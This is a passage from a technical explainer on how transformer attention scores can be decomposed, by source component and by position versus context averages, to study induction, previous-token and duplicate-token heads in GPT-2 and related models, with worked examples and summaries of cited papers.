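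Adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax, so it helps to subtract each row's mean from every map. Chen and colleagues measure a component's influence by its standard deviation along the row, which constants don't affect either. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the difference between two keys' scores. It examines L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying, on sentences such as "Anna and Paul came home, and Paul gave a book to". The head attends more to the name that should come next, here "Anna", than to the first "Paul". Splitting the score difference showed that most of it came from two heads in the previous layer, L9H6 and L9H9, on the query side, and from the first feed-forward layer on the key side.

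In an ordinary two-layer model, the map for the token embedding and the previous-token head should show the familiar line parallel to the diagonal, but other maps probably show it too. In Redwood's experiments, the induction heads also read transformed copies of the current token from other first-layer heads. Each of these heads should produce a similar line when it is on the query side and the previous-token head is on the key side. The attention grid shows one line however many maps contribute to it.

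The grid also doesn't show the K-composition. It shows the last A attending to B, but not that the match was with the A before B. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone who looked only at attention patterns would completely misunderstand the role of the previous-token head. Methods based on gradients can miss the K-composition too. In the worked example, a small increase in B's score raises its weight by about 0.026 times that increase. If the match added 10 to the score instead of 5, the factor would be 0.0002, because the weight would already be almost 1. A gradient-based method would then attribute almost nothing to the match, although its score component had doubled.

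*Induction in Both Directions* gives the clearest measured example, though for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens. The researchers split the score for attention from a hidden token to the place in the other copy where that token is visible. With 16 first-layer heads, each position's representation has 18 parts, so the score for each pair of positions has 324 components. In every induction head they selected, the largest component had the same first-layer head on both sides, either the previous-token head or its mirror image, a next-token head. This component was worth between 2.7 and 8.3 points, and every other component was below 2.4.

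The query in these models cannot come from the token embedding, because every hidden position has the same mask-token embedding. It must come from what a first-layer head writes at that position, so the induction heads in these models use both Q- and K-composition. An attention grid would not show this difference from ordinary induction heads.

The researchers also checked the split with prompts in which the token to the left of the gap supported one answer and the token to the right supported another. The models rated the two answers almost equally. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the right-hand token supported, and removing the next-token head had the opposite effect. Both results matched the labels from the split. The method is still limited because the components describe the score only at the correct position. A component of 2.4 would not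 direct attention anywhere if it were the same at every key, and many small components could together outweigh the largest one.

In larger models the number of parts grows with every layer, and the feed-forward layers add more. Chen and colleagues ranked the earlier attention heads that contributed to the keys of four known induction heads in GPT-2 small. Over 100 prompts, previous-token heads appeared in this ranking 98% of the time, with a median rank of 3.

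That ranking leaves out the first layer, whose components score highly on every prompt. Chen and colleagues compared prompts that repeat a name with similar prompts that do not. Without the repetition, components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier causal experiments had identified appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. They suggest that the first layer acts like a bias. A large component therefore shows that a part contributed to the score, but the contribution may be unrelated to the task.

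Chen and colleagues also tested their measure causally in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted one component's output from the input of all later attention layers and recorded how much prediction got worse. Within a layer, ranking components by score agreed well with ranking them by how much prediction got worse. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.96, including those from the same test on feed-forward layers. Each score is a sum over all later heads and many sentences, so the test supports the measure in general but not any single map.

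### Reading composition from the weights

A second approach needs only the model's weights, not text. It uses the composition score with which Elhage and colleagues identified their induction heads. They multiplied the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's QK matrix and divided the norm of the product by the product of the two norms. V-composition is measured the same way, with the later head's OV matrix replacing its QK matrix. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions the earlier one writes to, and 1 if each matrix uses only one direction and the two directions coincide. Randomly oriented matrices in a residual stream of $d$ dimensions score about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 when $d$ is 768, so Elhage and colleagues subtract a random baseline.

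A bug in the software behind the original figure affected this score. The software computed the norm after moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other, a shortcut that preserves eigenvalues but not norms. For K-composition, it therefore measured how much the induction head's query used the directions that the previous-token head had written to. A matching circuit should use those directions, so the figure highlighted induction and filtered out most other composition.

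The score can also be used to track how a circuit changes during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) measured K-composition scores in a two-layer model between every first-layer head and the two second-layer heads that became induction heads. In the later stages, the scores fell for first-layer heads other than the two that became previous-token heads.

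In larger models the score is much less informative. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed it for heads in GPT-2 small that were already known to work together, and found that these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. They therefore divided each matrix with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{r} s_r \, u_r v_r^{\mathsf T}$$

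Each piece reads a single direction $u_r$, writes to a single direction $v_r$, and has a strength $s_r$. A GPT-2 head has 64 of them. The whole head's squared composition score is a weighted average of its pieces' squared scores, so the average can hide one strong connection. If all 64 pieces are equally strong, 63 have the random score of 0.036, and one has 0.2, the whole head scores only 0.044.

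Merullo and colleagues found such outliers. L8H6 influences the queries of L9H9, a head that copies names, and so helps stop the model from repeating a name. One of L8H6's 64 pieces had a composition score with L9H9 five standard deviations above the average. Removing the highest-scoring piece from a head of this kind generally reduced the later head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%, although it made little difference for one of the four heads.

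The refinement did not work for induction. When Merullo and colleagues examined the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5, no piece stood out. A likely reason is that induction requires passing on more information. One direction is enough to encode which of two names to avoid, but a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, and this probably takes many directions.

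Merullo and colleagues could not compute these scores for Q- and K-composition in models with rotary encoding, because the rotation comes between the query and key matrices. In any model, the scores show only that a later head can read an earlier head's output. Whether it does so on a given text depends on what the earlier head wrote, which the maps record.

### Running the model on half its input

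*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes a simpler experiment on the two-layer model from TransformerLens. The experiment compares the attention of the previous-token head, L0H3, when the model runs with position embeddings only, token embeddings only, and both. The table gives the average result for a query at position 8 in random text.

| Input | Where L0H3 attends |
|---|---|
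| Position embeddings only | Almost entirely to position 7, one step back |
| Token embeddings only | Almost entirely to BOS |
| Both | Mostly to BOS and position 7, with about 0.07 each on positions 6 and 8 |

L0H0, the head that attends further back, behaves similarly. With only position embeddings, it puts about 0.59 of its attention two tokens back, 0.28 one token back and 0.10 three tokens back. Adding the token embeddings spreads its attention over roughly the last five tokens.

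The experiment shows clearly that position makes L0H3 attend one token back and that the token embedding of BOS makes it attend to the start. The softer peak is harder to explain, because apart from BOS, the token embeddings alone give about the same average score at every position, and softmax should cancel a constant.

In the first layer, a hidden state is the sum $e + p$ of a token embedding and a position embedding, so the attention score has four components: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The token-only run includes only the first component and the position-only run includes only the last. Both runs omit the two mixed components, which can favour some positions over others.

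Layer normalisation probably matters as well. Suppose that position alone gives the previous token a lead of 6 points over each of the eight other positions, and hence a weight of 0.98. Then add token embeddings that are as long as the position embeddings and at right angles to them. Every hidden state becomes $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, so normalisation divides the position part of both the query and the key by $\sqrt{2}$. This halves the lead to 3 points and reduces the weight to 0.72, even if the token embeddings contribute nothing to the score directly.

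In this example, splitting the full run's score by source would give a position component of 3, while the position-only run gives a score of 6. Both numbers are correct. The 3 is how much of the actual score came from position, and the 6 is what the score would be without the token embeddings.

In the second layer, splitting a score by source and removing a source can give completely different results, because removal changes everything downstream while splitting leaves the run unchanged. A source split of a textbook induction head shows nothing in the maps for the position embedding, because the head compares tokens. But without the position embeddings, L0H3 attends to BOS from everywhere and writes nearly the same vector at every position. The induction head then has no record of previous tokens to match, so the circuit should fail. The split doesn't show this dependence because it credits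 only L0H3, which wrote the vector, and not the position embeddings, which determined where L0H3 attended.

### Position 0 and the bias towards recent tokens

The position-only run also revealed an exception at position 1, where L0H3 does not attend back to position 0. With token embeddings included, its attention looks normal again, but induction still fails when [A] is at position 0 in place of BOS, as described earlier.

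The post does not claim that the first observation explains the second. The fault could be in the value that L0H3 copies from position 0, or in the induction head's queries and keys. Splitting the score by source could narrow this down. If the component for the token embedding and L0H3 is small at B, then L0H3 did not copy usable information about A. If that component is its normal size, some other component must be outweighing it.

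Splitting the score by source would also help explain why the induction head attends more to recent tokens, a bias that *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tentatively attributes to averaging in the first layer. In random text without repeats, L1H6 still attended more to later positions, and the trend extended noisily over 48 tokens.

The trend remained when the position embeddings and almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads were left out. An average of $n$ unrelated vectors is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as a single one. This ratio is 0.71 for an average of two vectors and 0.14 at position 50. The effect was much weaker in L0H7, which attends mostly to its own position and so averages less.

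This explains why the vectors get shorter, but not why a shorter vector should get more attention. Either the averaged vectors lower the score, and lower it less at later keys, or the shorter vectors leave a smaller standard deviation to divide by, which makes the other parts larger. In the first case, the maps for these heads would show negative values that approach zero at later keys.

The same post suggests that the first layer deletes the original position embeddings, in which case some head would write roughly their negative. Splitting the score by source would then show two large components of opposite sign, one for the position embedding and one for that head, even if the induction head has no net response to position. L0H4 also adds positional information to the residual stream, so a map labelled with a head's name may show mostly position.

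## How are position and context separated by averaging?

Splitting a hidden state by source shows which component added each part, but a single head can add information about both position and content. In *Uncovering Hidden Geometry in Transformers via Disentangling Position and Context*, Song and Zhong (2023, revised 2024) instead run a model on many texts and average its hidden states, once over texts and once over positions. These averages separate what depends on the position from what depends on the text. The method requires no knowledge of the model's components, so it works the same way at any layer.

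### The four parts

Take $C$ sequences of $T$ tokens each, and let $x_{c,t}$ be the hidden state at position $t$ of sequence $c$ in some layer. The position-context split is

$$x_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{res}_{c,t}$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states. The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all sequences, minus the global mean. The context part $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions of sequence $c$, again minus the global mean. The remainder $\text{res}_{c,t}$ is whatever is left:

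$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} x_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} x_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} x_{c,t} - \mu$$

$$\text{res}_{c,t} = x_{c,t} - \mu - \text{pos}_t - \text{ctx}_c$$

Suppose there are two sequences of two tokens, and each hidden state has two numbers. The states are (1, 0) and (3, 0) in the first sequence, and (1, 2) and (3, 4) in the second. The average of all four states is (2, 1.5). The two states at position 1 average to (1, 1), so the position part there is (1, 1) − (2, 1.5) = (−1, −0.5). The two states in the first sequence average to (2, 0), so the context part for that sequence is (2, 0) − (2, 1.5) = (0, −1.5).

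| Sequence | Position | Hidden state | Global mean | Position part | Context part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 1 | 2 | (3, 0) | (2, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, −1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 1.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| 2 | 2 | (3, 4) | (2, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) |

In every row, the four parts add up to the hidden state because the remainder makes up any difference. This would be true for any numbers. The split is exact, like the source split, but that doesn't show whether the model treats position and context separately.

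### The relation to analysis of variance

The same arithmetic underlies two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical method for studying how two factors, such as fertilizer and water, affect a measurement, such as crop yield. Here the factors are position and sequence, and the measurement is a vector instead of a single number. The position and context parts are the "main effects" of the two factors.

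In analysis of variance, the squared sizes of the parts add up to the total squared distance from the global mean. For the four example states, this total is 15, with 5 from the position parts, 9 from the context parts and 1 from the remainders. The products between different parts cancel because each part averages to zero over every factor it depends on. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) proves this property for a split with three factors, which has eight terms.

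The remainder holds everything that depends on position and text together, including which token is there. It cannot be separated into interaction and noise, because each position in a particular text gives only one hidden state. A crop experiment can separate the two by repeating each combination of fertilizer and water on several plots. The average for each combination shows whether the factors interact, and the variation between its plots shows how much is noise.

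### Running the method on a real model

Song and Zhong ran the models on thousands of sampled sequences, using up to 512 positions of each. The position part requires many sequences because the texts contain different words at a given position, and the effects of those words should cancel only when averaged over many texts. If the other contents of the hidden states were unrelated from text to text, averaging over 5,000 texts would leave about $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or 1.4%, of their typical size. The context part averages over at most 512 positions, which would leave about 4.4%, and probably more because the tokens of one text are related.

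They dropped the first token of each sequence. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found that hidden states in GPT-2's middle layers are much longer at the first position than at others. If one position part were 40 times as long as each of 511 others, it would account for 76% of the total squared length of all 512, and a plot of the position parts would show one distant point and a small cluster. Ning and colleagues often leave the first position out of their own plots for this reason.

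Many of Song and Zhong's findings don't hold in the final layer, probably because the model predicts the next token from the hidden state there, and that token usually depends on the context and the current token together. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give evidence for this from small six-layer models. One model learned to predict tokens generated by one of several tables of transition probabilities. To predict well, it had to infer which table was in use and look up the current token in it. Yan and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each combination of table and token, then calculated how much of the variation between these averages came from an interaction between the two. The share rose from below 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last. Another model learned to predict rolls of biased dice, where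 knowing the current roll doesn't help predict the next one once the bias is known. In that model, the interaction's share never exceeded 1.3%.

### What the parts look like in GPT-2

Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's roughly 500 position vectors lie near a space of only about 11 dimensions, although that many vectors could span about 500. The vectors also trace a smooth curve, so neighbouring positions have similar vectors. Smoothness and low dimension often go together. For example, a point that moves around a circle at a steady speed stays in two dimensions however many steps it takes, and a curve made of five such motions at different speeds fits into ten.

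*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, a LessWrong post, had already described this shape in the input vectors that GPT-2 learned for each position. Ning and colleagues had also found a similar curve in the middle layers. They averaged hidden states over texts and layers, then reduced the result to the six directions in which it varied most. All 15 plots of pairs of these directions showed a regular pattern. Ning and colleagues used a different collection of texts but the same kind of average as the position part, so their result is not an independent check on the method.

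The context parts form clusters, with sequences from the same document close together. Averaging alone should produce some clustering. If a text about Zambia has the token "Zambia" at 10 of 500 positions, that token's embedding has a weight of 2% in the average of the text's token embeddings, and other words common in such a text have weights of about 2%. Two extracts from the same document share many of these words. The clusters therefore show that hidden states in one document have something in common, but not that the model computes a representation of the document's topic.

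Song and Zhong also report that position parts and context parts are nearly orthogonal. The average cosine between them is about 0.05, against a random baseline of about 0.1. A cosine of 0 means two vectors are at right angles, and 1 means they point the same way. This average is informative only if it uses absolute values, because position parts and context parts each sum to zero, so their positive and negative dot products cancel.

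Averaging alone does not make the position and context parts nearly orthogonal. In the worked example, the position part (1, 0.5) and the context part (0, 1.5) have a cosine of 0.45, although the squared sizes of the parts add up exactly over the whole table. The analysis of variance guarantees that products between the parts cancel when summed over the table, but not that each pair of vectors is nearly orthogonal.

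### How strong is the evidence for near-orthogonality?

Almost any two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the absolute cosine between random directions averages only about 0.03. By that comparison, 0.05 is slightly more overlap than chance. A baseline of 0.1 corresponds to random directions in about 64 dimensions. This may be a reasonable allowance for hidden states not using all their dimensions equally, but how impressive the result is depends on which baseline is used.

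Yan and colleagues, one of whom worked on the original split, caution for the same reason that low overlap alone is weak evidence in their own work. They studied two subspaces in small models, one used for familiar tasks and the other for tasks outside the training set. The second started inside the first, and their overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new tasks, so the separation was learned. In the transition-table model, suppressing the second subspace erased 99.6% of what the model gained from context on new tasks but only 2.1% on familiar ones, while suppressing random directions erased about 3%.

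Other splits of this kind have produced parts that are further from orthogonal. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) divides the representations of words in language models into an effect of the word's class, an effect of the individual word and an interaction. The overlap between the word effect and the class direction was 3.9 to 13 times what chance would give, and it grew in wider models. This shows that near-orthogonality needs to be checked for each pair of factors, though it doesn't contradict Song and Zhong, who split representations by position and context.

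A few entries of a hidden state have far larger means and variances than the rest, and these "rogue dimensions" can dominate any comparison of angles. Subtracting the global mean removes the large means but leaves the large variances, so that study also divided each entry by its standard deviation before comparing angles.

### Why the angle matters

A head takes the dot product of a hidden state with certain directions. Suppose a head in the worked example uses the direction of the position parts, (1, 0.5), scaled to length 1. Moving from position 1 to position 2 changes the dot product by 2.24. Moving from sequence 1 to sequence 2 at the same position also changes it, by 1.34, because the context parts are not at right angles to that direction. The dot product therefore depends on both position and context, and a large value could come from either.

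The head could avoid this interference by reading along (1, 0), which the context parts don't affect. The signal from position would drop only slightly, from 2.24 to 2. So two kinds of information can be separable even when their directions overlap. With thousands of different contexts, however, the context parts may affect every direction. If the position and context parts are nearly orthogonal, the head can still read position at full strength with little interference.

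Position and context can affect each other in an attention score even when they are nearly orthogonal, because the QK matrix between the query and key states can turn a context direction into a position direction. For example, a head could attend to the start of the text only when the text is program code. Near-orthogonality makes the two kinds of information easy to read separately, but finding out how a head uses them requires looking at its QK matrix.

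### The kernel factorisation theorem

Song and Zhong turned this idea into a theorem about attention. Suppose that hidden states consist only of a position part and a context part. Write $p$ and $c$ for these parts on the query side, $p'$ and $c'$ for those on the key side, and $W$ for the QK matrix divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The score is a sum of four components, and the exponential in softmax turns this sum into a product:

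$$e^{(p+c)\,W\,(p'+c')^{\mathsf T}} = e^{p W p'^{\mathsf T}} \cdot e^{p W c'^{\mathsf T}} \cdot e^{c W p'^{\mathsf T}} \cdot e^{c W c'^{\mathsf T}}$$

This holds for any matrix and any vectors. But the same $W$ appears in all four factors, so a change to $W$ that improves how a head compares positions may disturb how it compares contexts.

The theorem assumes that position and context vectors are nearly orthogonal, and that $W$ is a sum of four pieces: one that compares position with position, one that compares context with context, and one for each mixed case. Each piece must be a limited combination of the position or context directions it compares. Under these assumptions, the exponential of the score is approximately the product of four factors, each of which depends on only one piece of $W$. The approximation improves as the overlap between position and context shrinks.

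The position-position piece responds to a vector only through the vector's dot products with position directions. These dot products are close to zero for a context vector, so the piece barely responds to it. Training can therefore adjust this piece without much effect on how the head compares contexts.

Three things limit how well the theorem applies to a trained head. It assumes the QK matrix has this form, but a trained matrix may not. The error also depends on dot products, not cosines. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.05 still have a dot product of 5, and an error of 0.6 in a score changes the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of 1.8. The theorem also leaves out the remainder, which turns out to be essential.

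### The context part cannot say where to attend

The context part is the same at every position in a text. For a given query, a component of the attention score with the context part on the key side therefore has the same value for every key, so softmax cancels it, just as it cancels a key bias. Components with the global mean on the key side cancel for the same reason.

With four parts on each side, a score has 16 components, but only the eight with the position part or the remainder on the key side can affect the attention pattern. In the theorem, two of the four factors cancel for the same reason whenever the query and keys come from one text. The other two can make a head favour certain positions, depending on the query's position and the text, but they cannot make it pick out one word over another. A head that finds a key by its content must use the remainder.

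The context part can still matter on the query side, where it can change which positions or tokens a head attends to most in a given text. To study induction heads, Song and Zhong also combine the context part and the remainder into a non-positional part, which is the hidden state minus the global mean and the position part.

Layer normalisation makes the cancellation inexact because its divisor differs from key to key, so even a constant part is scaled differently at each key. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) handles the same difficulty in the first layer by using a single typical length for all token embeddings. This gives approximate keys that separate position from token embeddings, and the paper finds that the resulting attention patterns closely match the real ones. Another option is to average the hidden states after normalisation instead of before.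 The four parts then add up exactly to the head's input, and the context part is again the same at every key.

### Does the model use the averaged parts?

A model might not use the averages that researchers compute over texts. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues tested this by removing parts of hidden states. They calculated the averages from 32,000 texts, using versions of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. One version had no position encoding, and another used rotary encoding. They removed each part from the first four tokens in the attention layers and measured perplexity, where lower is better.

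| Removed from the first four tokens | No position encoding | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.56 | 6.06 |
| Global mean and position part | over 1,000 | 12.28 |
| Position part only | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Non-positional part | 8.20 | 6.63 |

At these positions, the part common to all texts matters far more than the part that differs between them. Removing the position vectors from queries and keys also greatly reduced later tokens' attention to the first tokens. This experiment supports the view that the model relies on information in the averaged vectors.

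The size of the damage is harder to interpret. In the rotary model, removing only the position part did far more harm than removing the global mean along with it. Removing only the position part leaves the early tokens with a typical vector from the middle of a text, which may disrupt later layers more than having no such vector. The experiment also covers the beginning of a text, where Song and Zhong left out the first token as an outlier. Leaving it out makes the rest of the curve easier to see but excludes a position the model may depend on heavily. The evidence is weaker for later positions. Removing the position part from tokens 4 to 256 raised perplexity from 7.56 to 10.23 in the model without position encoding, but only from 6.06 to 6.11 in the rotary model.

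Yan and colleagues provide some causal evidence for averages over texts of the same kind. In their transition-table model, they averaged the hidden states for each table and replaced the corresponding part of a hidden state with a chosen mixture of these averages. The divergence between the model's predictions and those implied by the mixture fell from 0.23 to 0.06. These averages resemble context parts, except that each combines many sequences generated by the same table.

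### What ends up in the remainder

Most information about the current token goes into the remainder. If hidden states were just token embeddings, their average over thousands of texts would be almost the same at every position, so the position part would be close to zero. In the text about Zambia, the context part would contain 2% of the embedding of "Zambia" at every position, and the remainder would contain the other 98% where the token occurs. The output of a previous-token head ends up in the remainder in the same way.

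The remainder contains what an induction head needs to match tokens, so its name is misleading if it suggests noise. Song and Zhong acknowledge that they did not study the remainder thoroughly.

Yan and colleagues compute a separate term for the current token by averaging all hidden states with that token. At the last position of their sequences, the task and the current token together accounted for at least 92.9% of the variation in every layer of the dice and transition-table models. But the analysis covered only six tokens and three tasks, so every combination occurred many times. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, many combinations of token and text never occur.

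Part of the remainder also comes from how the context part is calculated. The average covers the whole sequence, including tokens that the causal mask hides from earlier positions. If a text mentions Zambia only in its second half, the context part includes some of that information at every position. The hidden states in the first half don't contain it, so their remainders must subtract it. A large remainder early in a text may therefore be a correction to the average rather than something the model computed.

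### How far the parts depend on the texts

The parts depend on both the model and the sample of texts. If the sample is all program code, the global mean includes whatever the model stores about code in general, but that information moves to the context parts if the sample also includes novels. If every text in the sample began with the same heading, the position parts would include the heading's words, because they would always occur at the same positions. The position part can therefore include anything typical of a place in the sampled texts, whichever component produced it, so it is not the same as a position embedding.

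The smooth curve also depends on what the model learned to do. Song and Zhong found no such smooth structure in a transformer trained on arithmetic. In a written sum, the next character may be a different digit place, a plus sign or the start of another number, so neighbouring positions can need very different treatment, whereas moving one word along in an essay usually changes little about what a position means.

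## What does the position-context split show about induction heads?

A source split gives every earlier component its own part, so the number of maps grows with depth. For a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, there are 67 parts on each side and 4,489 maps. The position-context split gives four main maps at any layer. Write a hidden state as $x_i = \mu + \text{pos}_i + n_i$, where $n_i$ is the non-positional part, or "content" for short. With $W$ for the head's QK matrix divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the attention score is

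$$\begin{aligned} s_{ij} = {} & \text{pos}_i W \text{pos}_j^{\mathsf T} + \text{pos}_i W n_j^{\mathsf T} + n_i W \text{pos}_j^{\mathsf T} + n_i W n_j^{\mathsf T} \\ & + \mu W (\text{pos}_j + n_j)^{\mathsf T} + x_i W \mu^{\mathsf T} \end{aligned}$$

The top line contains the position-position, position-content, content-position and content-content components, each named with the query's part first.

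The position-position component uses only averages over texts, so it can make a head attend one token back or to the start, but it can't respond to anything in a particular text. In the position-content component, the query's position affects which contents get attention. In the content-position component, the query's content affects which positions get attention, as when full stops attend to the start of the text. A match between two tokens has to appear in the content-content component, because the contents of the query and the key both vary from text to text.

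Content includes the context part, which softmax cancels on the key side. On the query side, the context part gives the same keys higher scores under every query, so it can add only vertical stripes to the content-content map. The slanted line of an induction head must therefore come from the remainders.

### The global mean

The last term, $x_i W \mu^{\mathsf T}$, has the mean on the key side. It is the same for every key in a row, so softmax cancels it. The term with the mean on the query side differs from key to key, so it remains after softmax. It works like a query bias and can make a head attend to BOS when there is nothing to match.

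Song and Zhong set the mean to zero for convenience when they derive the four components. They found that the mean had little effect in L10H7, a GPT-2 head, but one head is limited evidence, particularly since a few entries of a hidden state can have very large means. Leaving out the mean's term can't create or hide an induction line, because the term is the same for every query. But it could hide the reason a head attends to BOS, so the term is worth drawing as a fifth map.

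### How to make the maps

1. Run the model on several thousand ordinary texts and save the vectors that the head's layer reads, after layer normalisation.
2. Average these vectors to get the global mean and the position part for each position.
3. Run the model on a test sequence, such as 50 random tokens and an exact copy of them, and save the same vectors. Subtract the global mean and the position part from each one to get the content.
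4. Multiply the parts by the head's query and key matrices, take dot products and divide by $\sqrt{d_h}$. A query bias, if there is one, belongs with the mean on the query side.
5. Subtract each row's mean from every map, and draw the four maps on the same colour scale beside the full score and the attention pattern.

Before the row means come off, all the terms should add up to the model's own score, apart from any key bias.

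The texts used to compute the averages should not all repeat at the same position, or the position part would include any signal that a token had occurred before.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* describes first-layer heads in GPT-2 small using the fact that softmax turns a sum of components into a product. It first computes the pattern a head would have if the keys contained only position, called the positional kernel, and then reweights this pattern by the keys' content. Some kernels concentrate on nearby tokens, some decline slowly with distance, and some are nearly uniform. The query still includes the current token, so a kernel combines the position-position and content-position components.

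### What ideal heads look like

The split depends on the sample of texts, so applying it to BOS A B C A requires choosing a sample. Suppose every text in it is BOS followed by four tokens drawn at random from A, B and C. The ideal induction head from the worked example scores 5 when the current token matches the token before the key. For the query at the last A, its score splits as follows.

| Part of the score | Key: BOS | Key: A | Key: B | Key: C | Key: A |
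|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-content | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| Position-position | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Position-content and content-position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean on the query side | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mean on the key side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full score | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the content-content component distinguishes B from the C and A that follow it. The position-position component is not zero, even though the head has no access to position embeddings. Positions 0 and 1 always have BOS in their previous-token slot, so averaging assigns that BOS information to the position part. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts several hundred tokens long, the position-position component would almost disappear at the last A, and the content-content component would be close to 5 at B and 0 elsewhere.

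An ideal previous-token head can use an extra slot in the hidden state that contains a one-hot vector for the position. The head gives a score of 5 to the position just before the current one and 0 to all others. The position slot is the same in every text, so its content component is zero and the content-content map is blank. When the query is the last A, the position-position component is 3.8 at C and −0.2 or lower at the other keys. These values stay the same if other tokens replace A, B and C.

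Other mechanisms give other combinations of attention pattern and map:

| Mechanism | Where the last A attends | Map with the large scores |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | C | Position-position |
| Head that always attends two back | B | Position-position |
| Duplicate-token head, which attends to copies of the current token | The earlier A, and itself | Content-content |
| Induction by matching tokens | B | Content-content |
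| Induction by pointer | B | Content-position |

Three of these mechanisms attend mainly or only to B and have much the same attention pattern on this text, but the split distinguishes them. In the pointer design, a first-layer head copies the earlier A's position into the last A's hidden state. This position information changes from text to text, so averaging over texts leaves most of it in the content part. The keys compared with this information are ordinary position vectors. "Content" therefore means whatever varies between texts at a given position, which can include information about positions.

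### The case study

Song and Zhong drew these maps for selected heads in 12-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They describe three attention patterns. Some heads attend to tokens identical to the current one, and some attend to the token after an earlier match. The content-content component dominates in both patterns. Other heads attend to neighbouring tokens, mainly through the position-position component.

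Song and Zhong discuss all three patterns under the heading of induction heads, but only attention to the token after an earlier match is induction in the usual sense. Attention to neighbouring tokens is typical of previous-token heads, and attention to identical tokens is typical of duplicate-token heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the usual role of duplicate-token heads in GPT-2's circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence, which is to pass information to the heads that copy the name.

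Researchers can tell duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads apart with a repeated random sequence. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores every head on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens and their copies. Duplicate-token heads appear mainly in early layers, previous-token heads in middle layers, and induction heads in middle to late layers. Three duplicate-token heads score far above the others, but scores for the other two types decline gradually, so any cutoff for induction heads is somewhat arbitrary.

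The content-content map groups duplicate-token heads with induction heads, although they use different information. A duplicate-token head can work from the tokens alone, but an induction head needs information about what came before each one. *Attention Mean Fields* separates them by using a different kind of average to measure how well token types predict a head's behaviour without the particular context. The duplicate-token heads L3H0 and L0H1 rank near the bottom for dependence on context, as do three previous-token heads. The induction heads L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 are all in the top twenty.

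The weights may also explain why two of the four components tend to be small. Song and Zhong report that in most heads the QK matrix looks like the sum of a piece that compares a few position directions, a diagonal matrix, and noise. If position and content are at right angles and the diagonal entries are all equal, the two mixed components vanish. This is an idealization, and they describe it as a heuristic.

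However, a diagonal QK matrix is not enough for induction. It compares each direction with itself, so by default it matches a token with another copy of that token, as a duplicate-token head does. For an induction head, the diagonal has to appear after the previous-token head's OV matrix has transformed the token. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tested this in GPT-2 and several larger models by multiplying the QK matrices of induction heads by the OV matrices of previous-token heads. They found much larger diagonal entries than for random pairs of heads.

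### Do induction heads match tokens or memorize distances?

Song and Zhong conclude from the maps that induction heads match token information and do not memorize relative positions. The maps can test this because a head that had memorized the distance between repeats would have its line in the position-position map, even if it got a perfect induction score. A head that used pointers would have its line in the content-position map. Neither component was dominant in the induction heads that Song and Zhong show.

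Models can learn the positional solution, though. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, trained a one-layer model to copy the token that had followed a special "trigger" token. Each input vector already included the previous token, so one layer was enough. In each training sequence, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens came before the first trigger, and another $\ell$ came between the token after it and the second trigger. The right answer was always halfway through the sequence, so the model could find it by position or by matching the trigger.

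In the simplest case, with one trigger and one value of $\ell$, a single training step gives scores proportional to

$$\big([i = T] + [z_i = w]\big)\,\big([j \in \{\ell+2,\ \ell+3\}] + [z_{j-1} = w]\big)$$

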